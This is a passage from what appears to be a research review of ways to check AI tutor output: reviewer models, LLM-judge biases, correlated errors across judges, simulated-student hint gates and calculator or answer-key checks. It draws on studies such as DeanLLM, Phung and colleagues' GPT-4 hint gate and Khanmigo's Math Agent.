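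One likely reason is that separate samples don't influence one another, whereas a persuasive mistake can spread through a debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), which introduced the version that Huang and colleagues tested, reports that debates usually ended in agreement, but not always on the right answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found signs of the same problem in a small test of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On two sets of questions, the share that at least one copy answered correctly fell by two percentage points during debate. On a set of hard arithmetic questions, debate also used 22,346 tokens per problem, compared with 12,461 for self-correction and 1,811 for a single answer.

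Comparing methods by number of calls can still favour critique, because prompts that contain earlier drafts use more tokens per call. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) therefore compared methods at equal token use, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Repeated sampling beat both Self-Refine and Reflexion, a similar method that also keeps a record of past failures.

Unlike voting, critique with a good checker can choose a right answer that only a few samples reached. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared the computation the two methods need, using Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics. A model trained to write out checks of each solution needed eight times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat the best voting result by 3.8%.

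## A second model that approves or rejects feedback

A reviewer model can judge messages that have no final answer to vote on, because it needs only the draft, the student's work and a list of criteria. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DeanLLM*, designed a detailed version of this check for written feedback on assignments:

1. **Draft.** The tutor model reads the assignment and the student's submission and writes feedback.
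2. **Score.** The reviewer model reads the same material along with the draft, and scores the draft on 16 dimensions.
3. **Decide.** The reviewer approves the draft, picks the best of several drafts, or asks the tutor for a new one.

Six of the dimensions rate the content from 0 to 2 for qualities such as specificity and clarity. Seven record whether the feedback does certain things, such as suggesting next steps. The other three record whether the feedback contradicts the assignment or submission, contradicts itself, or contradicts known facts. A message with any of these hallucinations gets a safety score of 0 out of 100.

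To test reviewer models, three researchers labelled 200 pieces of feedback by eight OpenAI and Google models. The feedback was on computer science submissions that o4-mini had written to imitate real students' work, to protect privacy. Qian and colleagues then compared four OpenAI models as reviewers, prompted with and without labelled examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (gave it further training) on the human labels. The reviewer that agreed best with the humans overall then scored 2,000 messages from ten tutor models, half of them about real submissions.

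### Accurate reviewers that miss most errors

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 agreed with 81.3% of the human labels for hallucinations. But both the model and the humans answered "no hallucination" most of the time, so they would have agreed on about 70.7% of labels by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

That gives (0.813 − 0.707) / (1 − 0.707), or about 0.36, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The prompted reviewers scored from 0.115 to 0.430.

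The published accuracy, kappa and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) are enough to work out how many hallucinations each reviewer caught. They all fit a test set of 100 messages with three yes/no labels each, in which the humans marked 62 of the 300 labels as hallucinations:

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Kappa | Caught, of 62 | False alarms, of 238 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging nothing | 79.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
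| GPT-4.1, no examples | 80.7% | 0.115 | 5 | 1 |
| o3-pro, no examples | 83.7% | 0.308 | 14 | 1 |
| o3-pro, with examples | 86.0% | 0.430 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on labels | 81.3% | 0.362 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on labels with explanations | 63.3% | 0.237 | 46 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on both sets | 50.7% | 0.175 | 57 | 143 |

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 missed 60% of the hallucinations and was only two percentage points more accurate than a reviewer that approved every message would be. The most accurate reviewer, o3-pro with examples, missed 68%.

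Accuracy is even less informative when errors are rarer. In the Munich statistics course, where Herklotz and colleagues found errors in 7% of messages, a reviewer that approved everything would be 93% accurate. If the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had the same error recall and false alarm rate there as in the table, and these rates applied to whole messages, then out of 1,000 messages it would stop 28 of the 70 wrong ones and 74 of the 930 correct ones. Its accuracy would be only 88%, but it would raise precision from 93% to 95.3%. With o3-pro's rates, the reviewer would reach almost the same precision, 95.2%, without stopping any correct messages.

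The last two rows also differ in ways that a ranking by accuracy doesn't show. Training on explanations made GPT-4.1 flag far more messages, so it caught most of the hallucinations but rejected many sound messages. Qian and colleagues treat this as a failure, which it would be if the system withheld every rejected draft. If a rejection only leads to another call to the tutor, a high error recall may be worth some false alarms, though a false alarm rate of 60% would keep the tutor rewriting correct feedback.

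### Weak points in the test

The human coders could see labels and explanations from o3 and o3-pro while labelling hallucinations. They made the final decisions, but the suggestions may have influenced them. When prompted with examples, o3-pro flagged 20 hallucinations, all of which matched the human labels. Either o3-pro was very precise or the coders tended to accept its suggestions, and the study has no independent labels to show which. The coders may also have missed some errors that o3-pro missed, in which case its real recall is below 32%.

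The comparison with human performance is also weak. Qian and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.704 for the three coders on hallucinations, but the individual values of 0.812, 0.535 and 0.669 average 0.672. More importantly, these values come from a separate set of 16 messages the coders used to practise with the rubric. With only about 48 labels per coder, a few different decisions would change the result noticeably. Humans probably agreed better than the models, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

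Choosing the reviewer by overall agreement also favored a model that was not the best at rating hallucinations. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had the highest kappa across all 16 dimensions (0.686), largely because it was better at rating content, but o3-pro with examples had a higher kappa on hallucinations. A school that mainly wants to stop false statements should choose a reviewer by what share of them it catches and how often it wrongly flags true ones.

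The chosen reviewer also flagged messages less often on the larger set. Its 44 flags in the test must have covered at least 15 of the 100 messages, but it flagged only about 4% of the 2,000 benchmark messages. By tutor, the rate was 19.5% for GPT-4.1 nano, 1% for GPT-4.1 and 0.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the ten tutors came from the same model lines as those in the test, so a change of tutors does not explain the drop. At the false-alarm rate seen in the test, false alarms alone should have produced more flags than this. The benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how often these tutors hallucinate, though it does suggest that the smallest OpenAI model was the least reliable.

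The study tested only the scoring step. No tutor rewrote its feedback after a review, and no student saw the feedback. The study therefore does not show whether a new draft would correct the flagged error or introduce another, whether the reviewer would choose the most accurate of several drafts, or whether students would learn more. Each message was a single comment on a finished assignment, so the results may not apply to a conversation in which the student replies.

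### Reviewing study-skills prompts

In a related study from the same group, *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if the writer and the reviewer are separate. Its scaffolds were short messages that encourage good study habits, such as checking the time left or rereading the task. The researchers recorded how 66 Australian students aged 12 to 15 worked on a 45-minute essay. GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro then each wrote 198 scaffolds based on these records. The students never saw the scaffolds.

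The prompt told the model which habits to encourage, so one check was to list the habits that each scaffold actually mentioned. In the single-agent version, the model that wrote the scaffold added the list at the end of the same reply. In the multi-agent version, a separate call received the finished scaffold and made the list. Two human experts provided the correct lists for 72 scaffolds:

| Model | Accuracy, same reply | Accuracy, separate call | Kappa, same reply | Kappa, separate call |
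|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 83.0% | 93.1% | 0.464 | 0.808 |
| Gemini-Pro | 78.6% | 85.4% | 0.428 | 0.603 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.1% | 80.3% | 0.482 | 0.526 |

Separating the two jobs clearly helped GPT-4-Turbo, but the researchers overstate their results when they conclude that it significantly helped every model. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell slightly, and its small gain in kappa is within the margin of error. The comparison is also uneven, because each single-agent list covered only the model's own 24 scaffolds, while each separate reviewer read all 72.

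"Multi-agent" may also be an overstatement, since the reviewer could be the same model as the writer, called again with a new prompt. Some of the benefit may come from the fresh prompt and not from a second opinion, as in Chain-of-Verification, where answering questions in a separate prompt improved fact-checking. The task was also easier than finding a false statement, because it only required recognising which habits a short message mentioned.

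The other check asked a model to compare two scaffolds written from the same prompt and choose the better one. To test whether this would filter out hallucinations, human experts examined 432 scaffolds and found 48 that clearly violated the instructions. The experts' initial agreement was slightly worse than chance (a kappa of −0.09) and became perfect only after they discussed their disagreements and refined the rubric. The researchers paired each faulty scaffold with every sound one from the same prompt and showed the model each of the 80 pairs in both orders.

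GPT-4-Turbo avoided the faulty scaffold in 70% of the comparisons, Gemini-Pro in 52% and GPT-3.5-Turbo in 48%. Guessing would score 50%, so only GPT-4-Turbo appeared useful.

But much of GPT-4-Turbo's result may come from a preference for its own writing. It wrote none of the 48 faulty scaffolds, but it wrote the sound scaffold in 48 of the 80 pairs. Across all the scaffolds in the study, it chose its own over another model's about 76% of the time. A judge that favored its own scaffolds at that rate, and guessed when neither was its own, would avoid the faulty one in about 66% of these comparisons, which is within the margin of error of GPT-4-Turbo's 70%. Testing it on pairs written entirely by other models would show whether it can detect the faults.

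### Position, length and self-preference

Qian and colleagues also tested for three known biases of language models as judges:

- **Position bias** is a tendency to choose a text because of where it appears in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the order of two scaffolds, the judges kept the same verdict in only 71% to 77% of cases. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo usually switched in favour of whichever came first, while Gemini-Pro showed no clear preference for either position.
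- **Length bias** is a tendency to prefer longer texts. The prompt allowed 100 words. When only one scaffold in a pair exceeded the limit, all three judges were more likely to choose it, even though it broke an instruction. The effect was about four times as strong for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro as for GPT-4-Turbo.
- **Self-preference** is a tendency to favour one's own output. GPT-4-Turbo chose its own scaffolds about 25 percentage points more often than the other two judges chose them. The other judges showed almost no preference for their own.

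GPT-4-Turbo may have been right to prefer its own scaffolds, since they contained no clear hallucinations and followed the instructions best. The weaker judges may have been unable to tell that these scaffolds were better. Separating bias from good judgement would require human ratings of overall quality, which the study did not collect.

These models date from 2023, and newer judges have largely overcome position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that it had almost disappeared from the language models of 2026, but all five models tested were still biased towards longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, but it used only one set of instructions and warns against assuming that the bias has gone. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones.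 All five models in that study correctly chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete.

Position bias affects a tutor only if the reviewer compares drafts. A simple safeguard is to run each comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if the verdicts match. A bias towards longer drafts could affect tutoring more, because a longer hint is more likely to give away the answer.

The choice of reviewing model may matter more than any of these biases. On a set of difficult comparisons in *Reliability without Validity*, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875, GPT-5.4 reached 0.606 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.487. A current model would therefore probably review feedback better than the one Qian and colleagues fine-tuned, though nobody has repeated their test to confirm this.

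### Whether different models make different mistakes

A reviewer from another company should be less likely to share the tutor's mistakes, but it may still share many of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

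In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, one model judged others using its own answers as the answer key. The judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger ones, because it rejected right answers when its own were wrong. A weak reviewer could likewise reject a strong tutor's correct messages.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much the errors of recent AI judges overlap. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of replies and asked which was better. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, when one judge is wrong about a pair, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

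To express how much independent evidence a group of judges provides, researchers use an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 votes. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a typical single judge.

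Using a model from another company did little to reduce shared errors here. The correlation between errors was about the same for leading models from different companies (0.42) as for three Gemini models (0.40). The leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of five small open models (0.07), but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. Adding them to the six leading models raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%, so adding independent judges is of limited use if they are often wrong.

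Larger panels have the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. The best single model matched or beat the panel on each of three datasets, although Kohli identified it only after seeing the results.

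Kohli's study used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagree about many of the sentences. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) raises a similar possibility for grading with a rubric, where different kinds of judges repeated one another's mistakes. Unstated grading conventions, disagreement among the human raters, or similar training could partly explain that repetition. But ambiguity is unlikely to explain all the shared errors in Kohli's study, because the same calculation gave human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

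Models' mistakes also overlap on questions with more definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In a small exploratory test of GPT-4.1 and Claude models on science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some shared mistakes that each model repeated consistently, as in the finance test described earlier.

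Other evidence still favours using a different model to check a tutor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Lu and colleagues found that as models became better at solving problems, they were more likely to approve wrong solutions from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to approve those from other families. The benefit of checking was largest in mathematics and logic.

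These results are compatible with the high correlations between leading models, because a different model can be a better reviewer and still share many of the tutor's mistakes. Lu and colleagues also tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the advantage of switching model families may be smaller for the most capable models. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which errors they share.

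### Tutors with a built-in critic

Not all reviewers in recent tutors check facts. In *REAT* (2026), a mathematics tutor, a critic model scores each message from 0 to 4 on five qualities: scaffolding, attribution, empathy, teaching focus and strategy adaptation. Scaffolding measures whether the message leaves the thinking to the student, and attribution measures whether it identifies the student's real difficulty. Another model revises messages that score poorly. The critic does not score factual accuracy, so a hint could pass with an incorrect step in it.

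*EduGuard* (2026), a programming tutor, measures how a verifier affects hallucinations. The tutor retrieves course material, decides how much help to give, drafts a reply and sends the draft to the verifier, a natural language inference model that judges whether one text supports another. Without the verifier, the hallucination rate nearly doubled. Having the tutor model check its own reply gave worse results than using the separate verifier.

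EduGuard's developers conclude that separating the writer from the checker matters. But their experiment changed two things at once, because the replacement checker was the same model as the tutor and also a different kind of checker from the original. A general-purpose model from another company, given the same course material, would have tested separation more directly. The result is still better evidence for a separate check than agreement scores alone, because the experiment measured what happened to the tutor's replies.

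The developers also had to tune the verifier's threshold. At 0.10, the strictest setting, EduGuard hallucinated least but rejected too many acceptable replies. At 0.30, it answered more often but made more unsupported claims. The developers chose 0.20, but a course with different material or a different tutor model might need another setting.

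## Testing a hint on a simulated student

A programming tutor can test a draft instead of asking a reviewer model for an opinion, because running the tests shows whether a repair worked. *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) describes a check based on this idea that decides whether a student sees an explanation of a bug. A weaker language model acts as a simulated student. If the explanation is right, this model should find the student's code easier to fix with it than without it.

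### From a failing test to a decision

GPT-4 is the tutor and GPT-3.5 the simulated student. For each buggy program, the procedure is:

1. **Find a failing test.** The software runs the student's program on the course's test suite and records the first failure: the input, the expected output and the actual output.
2. **Find a fix.** GPT-4 writes ten repaired programs. The software discards any that fail a test and keeps the one that changes the student's code least.
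3. **Explain and hint.** GPT-4 receives the problem, the student's code, the failing test and the fixed program. It writes a detailed explanation of the bug, then a one-sentence hint that leaves the repair to the student.
4. **Repair without the explanation.** GPT-3.5 tries ten times to fix the code, and n1 is the number of attempts that pass every test.
5. **Repair with the explanation.** GPT-3.5 tries ten more times, and n2 is the number that pass.
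6. **Decide.** The software sends the hint if n2 is at least n1 and, in addition, either n2/10 is at least 0.5 or n2/10 exceeds n1/10 by at least 0.25. Otherwise it starts again, for up to three rounds, after which the student gets no automatic hint.

The first condition rejects explanations that make the repair harder. The second rejects a useless explanation when GPT-3.5 fails every time with or without it. With ten attempts, the 0.25 margin matters only if n1 is 0 or 1, where it lets through a few explanations that led to three or four successes.

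In one case, a student's palindrome checker reversed a list in place, so it compared the reversed list with itself and accepted every word. GPT-4 explained that the function should receive a copy of the list. GPT-3.5 fixed the program twice without this explanation and six times with it, so the software sent the student the hint.

Another student had to merge two strings by alternating their letters, but the student's program put the second string's letter first whenever that string was longer. GPT-4 wrongly attributed the bug to the way the program cut up the longer string. GPT-3.5 fixed the program eight times without this explanation and never with it (n1 = 8, n2 = 0). The next two rounds also ended with n2 = 0, and the student got no hint.

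The prompt for step 5 tells GPT-3.5 to declare the explanation bad and stop if anything in it is incorrect or confusing, so the gate relies partly on GPT-3.5 acting as a reviewer. Some scores of zero may therefore come from refusals rather than misguided repairs.

### How much the gate added

The test covered 79 Python programs: 25 for five basic algorithm problems, 24 for an exercise on regular expressions (patterns for finding text) and 30 for a data analysis exercise. Two tutors rated the hints and counted one as good only if it was correct, useful and easy to understand, and didn't give away the repair. The tutors also wrote their own hints and rated each other's.

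| Precision | Basic algorithms | Regular expressions | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 66.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 with the failing test | 72.0% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4 with the failing test and fixed program | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| The same, with the gate | 94.7% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

With the gate, coverage was 76.0% on basic algorithms, 87.5% on regular expressions and 73.3% on data analysis. The other methods covered every program.

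These counts convert the percentages to programs and average the two raters. GPT-4 alone gave 60.5 good hints and 18.5 bad ones. Adding the failing test and the fixed program to the prompt changed this to 70.5 good and 8.5 bad. Adding the gate left 59.5 good hints, 2.5 bad ones and 17 programs with no hint. The test results and fixed code turned ten bad hints into good ones, while the gate removed six more bad hints but also eleven good ones. The gate did particularly poorly in data analysis, where it reduced bad hints from two to one and good hints from 28 to 21. A course that already has a test suite should put the test results in the tutor's prompt before considering a gate.

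The gate matched the human tutors' precision, but the tutors had to respond to every program. Their precision might also have been higher if they could have skipped the hardest fifth.

Much of the coverage came from the repeated rounds, as only 44 of the 79 programs got a hint in the first round. If the first-round hints were as good as those in the version without a gate, the gate had an error recall of about 71% and a false alarm rate of about 41%. The second and third rounds recovered 18 good hints without adding any bad ones. But each round takes 31 model outputs (ten fixes, one explanation with its hint and twenty repairs), so a single hint can take 93 outputs over three rounds.

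The comparison with unaided repair mattered more than the exact thresholds. A simpler rule, which accepted any hint with n2 at least equal to n1, sent six more hints, five of them good. Ignoring n1 and requiring only five successes lowered precision on basic algorithms from 94.7% to 86.8%. Testing the short hint instead of the detailed explanation also did worse on basic algorithms, with 89.3% precision and only 56% coverage.

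### Why GPT-4 was a worse simulated student

When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the simulated student, precision on basic algorithms fell to 84.8%, barely above the 82.0% without the test. GPT-4 tended to fix the program even when the explanation was wrong, so bad hints passed.

A weak reviewer model is a problem because its assessment determines what the student sees. In this gate, the test suite determines whether a repair works, so the simulated student doesn't need good judgement, but its success must depend on the explanation. GPT-3.5 could usually fix the string-merging program by itself, but it failed every time it was given the wrong explanation. If a model repairs a program ten times out of ten with or without the hint, its success is no evidence that the hint is good, yet the gate lets the hint through.

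The experiment does not show that weakness alone made the difference, because GPT-4 was both a stronger student and the model that had written the explanations. Using a strong model from another company would have separated the two effects. Today's cheap models may also be too good at repairing beginners' code, so a developer would have to choose the simulated student by testing several models on hints already known to be good or bad.

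An earlier system from the same group used closely related models as the tutor and the simulated student. *Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models* (Phung, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) introduced PyFiXV, which handles syntax errors, the mistakes that stop Python from reading a program. Codex, an OpenAI model for code, writes a fix and an explanation. An editing version of Codex then tries ten times to repair the program by following the explanation. PyFiXV sends the feedback if enough of these repairs match the original fix, ignoring spacing and comments. It does not compare them with repairs attempted without the explanation.

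PyFiXV lets a teacher choose a target precision, then uses a set of rated examples to find the settings that reach it with the highest coverage. With a target of 70%, precision on programs from TigerJython, a learning environment for beginners, rose from 38.9% to 76.0%, but coverage fell from 92.5% to 31.2%. On programs from the contest site Codeforces, precision rose from 55.2% to 72.4% and coverage fell from 98.8% to 64.2%. A perfect gate could have reached the same precision with coverage of 47.1% on TigerJython and 75.0% on Codeforces, so PyFiXV also withheld many good explanations.

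### What the method needs, and what students thought of the hints

The 79 programs came from only seven exercises, and no students saw the hints. The method also depends on a good test suite. The regular expression exercise had a single test, which a wrong repair could pass by luck. Having a model write the missing tests is risky. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) found that 92.5% of the written hints were helpful, but only 66% of the AI-generated test cases were valid.

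In mathematics, an answer key can replace the tests. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) counts a hint as good if a simulated student's revised answer is correct, and separately checks whether the hint contains the answer. Without the second check, a hint that gives away the answer would pass easily. Phung and colleagues' gate can also let such hints through, and relies on GPT-4 to follow the instruction not to reveal too much.

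Two later trials used the group's hints in an online data science course at the University of Michigan, but without the simulated student. The first, *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025), compared students' and experts' ratings of 139 hints from GPT-4, which had been given the program's output and a corrected version of the program. Experts approved 105 (76%), but students found 37 of those unhelpful. Ten of the 37 were less detailed than the student seemed to want, and eight missed the student's main concern. For example, one student was unsure how to combine spreadsheets, but the hint was about the file path. A simulated student that sees only the code and the explanation would not catch this kind of mismatch.

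In the second trial, reported in *Closing the Loop* (Phung, Choi and colleagues, 2025), students rated 146 of 673 GPT-4o hints (22%) as unhelpful. They could then ask an instructor, but did so only 16 times.

A hint that helps a model repair a program may also make little difference to whether students finish the assignment. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, students solved assignments at very similar rates whichever type of hint they received, and even when they saw only compiler errors.

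### How closely simulated students resemble real ones

GPT-3.5 was told to fix the code in this gate, not to imitate a beginner. Its mediocre programming ability is enough to expose many wrong explanations. Predicting whether a hint will help a particular learner is harder, because the model has to make that learner's mistakes. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this difficulty the competence paradox, in which a capable model can't set aside what it knows, even when told to act like a novice.

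*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with those of real middle school students in mathematics tutoring. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 with ordinary prompts made the same error only 2% to 3% of the time, and small Llama models trained on real dialogues did so 5% to 8% of the time. The rate for GPT-4.1 rose to only 19% when the prompt summarised how the student behaved in that same conversation. No simulation could predict every error, but these rates are far too low for a developer to assume that a simulated student needs the same help as the real one.

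Conversation seems to make the problem worse. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied cases in which models playing young pupils had shown knowledge that their assigned profile ruled out. When they repeated the subtraction cases with GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played the pupil, it broke the profile again in 61.7% of trials when given only the teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% when also given the earlier conversation. More capable models generally kept to the profile better, but extra reasoning did not reliably help.

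Stronger models can also be better at acting out a specific misconception. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) described a Python misconception to 13 models and asked them to answer multiple-choice and true/false questions as a student who held it. Claude Opus 5 chose the matching wrong answer 96.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 38.3% of the time. Training on code seemed to make models worse at this. Qwen3-Coder-30B chose the matching wrong answer 45.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size.

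This is compatible with GPT-3.5's advantage over GPT-4 because the tasks differ. Yeltekin told the models which misconception to adopt and listed the matching answer among the options, whereas the hint gate's simulated student gets no description of what the learner believes. A strong model given such a description might work well in the gate, but the 2023 experiments did not test this.

Simulated mistakes can be convincing without being representative of the mistakes students make. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, had models write Java programs with one logical error each. Two annotators took 83.7% of Claude Sonnet 4's programs for student work, although the study does not report how often they recognised real student work. They also rated the model's errors as more plausible than the real ones. About 68% of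 the model's errors were faulty conditions or boundary mistakes, such as counting one step too far, compared with 37% of the students' errors. Real programs more often had several faults at once or took the wrong approach, and it is harder to choose a useful hint for such programs.

Training a model on real students' work simulates students better than prompting does. In *ParaStudent* (2025), Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 6,911 submissions from an introductory programming course at Berkeley. Given a student's earlier attempts and the AI tutor's feedback, the models wrote the next attempt. On new problems, the better model's attempts predicted when real students had applied the feedback relatively successfully, with an AUROC of 0.80. Prompted models, including GPT-5, scored 0.51 to 0.58, little better than guessing. Their code was too good and didn't reproduce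 the students' gradual trial and error.

Niousha and colleagues propose using these simulations to pick out feedback for instructors to review before a tutor goes live. They did not test them for screening individual messages before students see them. The models also see each student's earlier attempts, so part of the score may come from recognising struggling students rather than poor feedback.

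Other researchers are trying to remove knowledge from the model itself, as in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026). *StudentSim* (2026) trains simulators on individual learners' records and scores them separately on how closely they match the learner and on whether they reach the right answer with guidance. A simulator could do well on the second measure, which is close to what the hint gate uses, and still match the student poorly. This matters more if developers use simulated students to train a tutor as well as check it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that a tutor optimised against one simulator can learn shortcuts that work only on that simulator.

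## Calculators, answer keys and proof checkers

The simulated-student gate used a test suite, not a model, to decide whether a repair worked. Calculators, answer keys, proof checkers and course texts can serve a similar purpose in subjects where there is no program to run. They help because they aren't prone to the same errors as the model. For example, an algebra program rejects the step from 3x − 5 = 10 to 3x = 5 even if the explanation is convincing.

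Outside information can also lower the false alarm rate, which matters most for a tutor that is already accurate. A calculator that receives the right equation flags almost no correct drafts as wrong.

The difficulty is in getting the right equation to the calculator. Students and tutors write sentences, so a language model usually does the conversion. If it copies the equation as 3x + 5 = 10, the calculator will solve the wrong problem perfectly. Each tool also answers only a narrow question:

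| Tool | Takes in | Returns | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator or algebra program | An expression or equation | A value, a solution, or whether two expressions are equal | Whether the equation fits the word problem |
| Answer key | An answer, sometimes with its steps | A match or a mismatch | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer, and mistakes in the key |
| Proof checker | A proof in a formal language | Acceptance, or an error at a particular line | Whether the formal proof means what the student wrote |
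| Course text | A claim and some passages | Whether the passages support the claim | Whether the text is right and the claim answers the question |

### Khanmigo's Math Agent

Khanmigo, the AI tutor that the nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023, combines several of these tools. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, describe what happens when a student working on an exercise sends a message:

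1. **Screen.** The software moderates the student's message.
2. **Calculate.** A component called the Math Agent, itself a language model, looks for errors in the student's mathematics. It can run calculations in Python, using one library for numbers (NumPy) and another for algebra (SymPy).
3. **Reply.** The software adds the agent's findings to the tutor model's prompt, and the tutor writes its message.

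The Math Agent checks the student's mathematics before the tutor replies, but nothing in this workflow checks the tutor's finished draft. If a student writes 3x = 5, the agent can report that the step is wrong, but the tutor could still explain the correction badly.

Students can also bring problems from elsewhere, for which Khan Academy has no answer key. If these are mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3-mini writes a solution and step-by-step hints for the tutor to consult. Any mistake by o3-mini becomes part of the tutor's reference material.

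Two undated blog posts, from around the time Khanmigo moved from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, describe other measures. According to Khan Academy's *Why We're Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring*, Khanmigo had begun to send numerical problems to a calculator instead of predicting the answer. Before replying, it also wrote out the ways a student might have reached an answer. In *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, explains that this reasoning stays hidden from the student. She adds that the software gives the model human-written steps, hints and solutions, along with text descriptions of graphics, which the model had sometimes misread.

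The hidden reasoning brings in no outside information, so it resembles what current reasoning models already do. The human-written solutions do, but as on the Munich platform, they go into the prompt, and no separate step compares the reply with them.

DiCerbo states that the hidden reasoning significantly improved conversations about mathematics, that human-written material made Khanmigo more accurate, and that Khanmigo was much better than GPT-4o alone at catching mistakes. The posts include no figures for these claims. According to the earlier post, Khanmigo sometimes misjudged a student's work even when its own calculation was right.

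Udeshi and colleagues do give numbers, mostly for delay and student behaviour in live experiments. They track mathematical errors with a judge model. In a test against human experts, the judge missed 41% of the errors the experts found and wrongly flagged 5% of the accurate cases. Its other scores imply that about one in eight cases in the test contained an error, and that more than a third of its flags were wrong. The researchers correct their estimates for these error rates, but they don't publish a comparison of mathematical errors with and without the Math Agent, so the number of errors it prevents is unknown.

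### Answer keys written by a model

A language model can check a reply written in sentences, which a calculator can't, by comparing it with a stored solution. Petukhova and colleagues designed a prompt for this when they scored mathematics tutors. The judge model receives the conversation, a correct solution, a note on whether the student is right, a reference reply and the reply to judge. It sorts any error into categories such as an invented detail in the student's work, an invented detail in the problem, or incorrect feedback. A school could use a similar prompt to screen replies to problems with stored solutions, although a live tutor would have no reference reply.

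The answer key can be wrong, especially if a model wrote it. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that comments on first-year proofs at Imperial College London. In its most consistent version, a model adapts a general marking rubric to the question and uses the resulting mark scheme to write feedback. The version on the college's homework platform also used unedited solutions that OpenAI's o1-mini had generated in advance.

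In one test, the task was to prove that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. The sample proof was correct. Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, so infinitely many primes must share one of those remainders. Adding 5 to a prime with remainder 1, or 7 to a prime with remainder 5, gives a multiple of 6. But GPT-4.1's mark scheme favoured writing 6n as 3 + (6n − 3), which fails because 6n − 3 is always divisible by 3. GPT-4.1 criticised the correct proof and recommended this broken method instead. OpenAI's o4-mini also started from a different solution but judged the proof valid.

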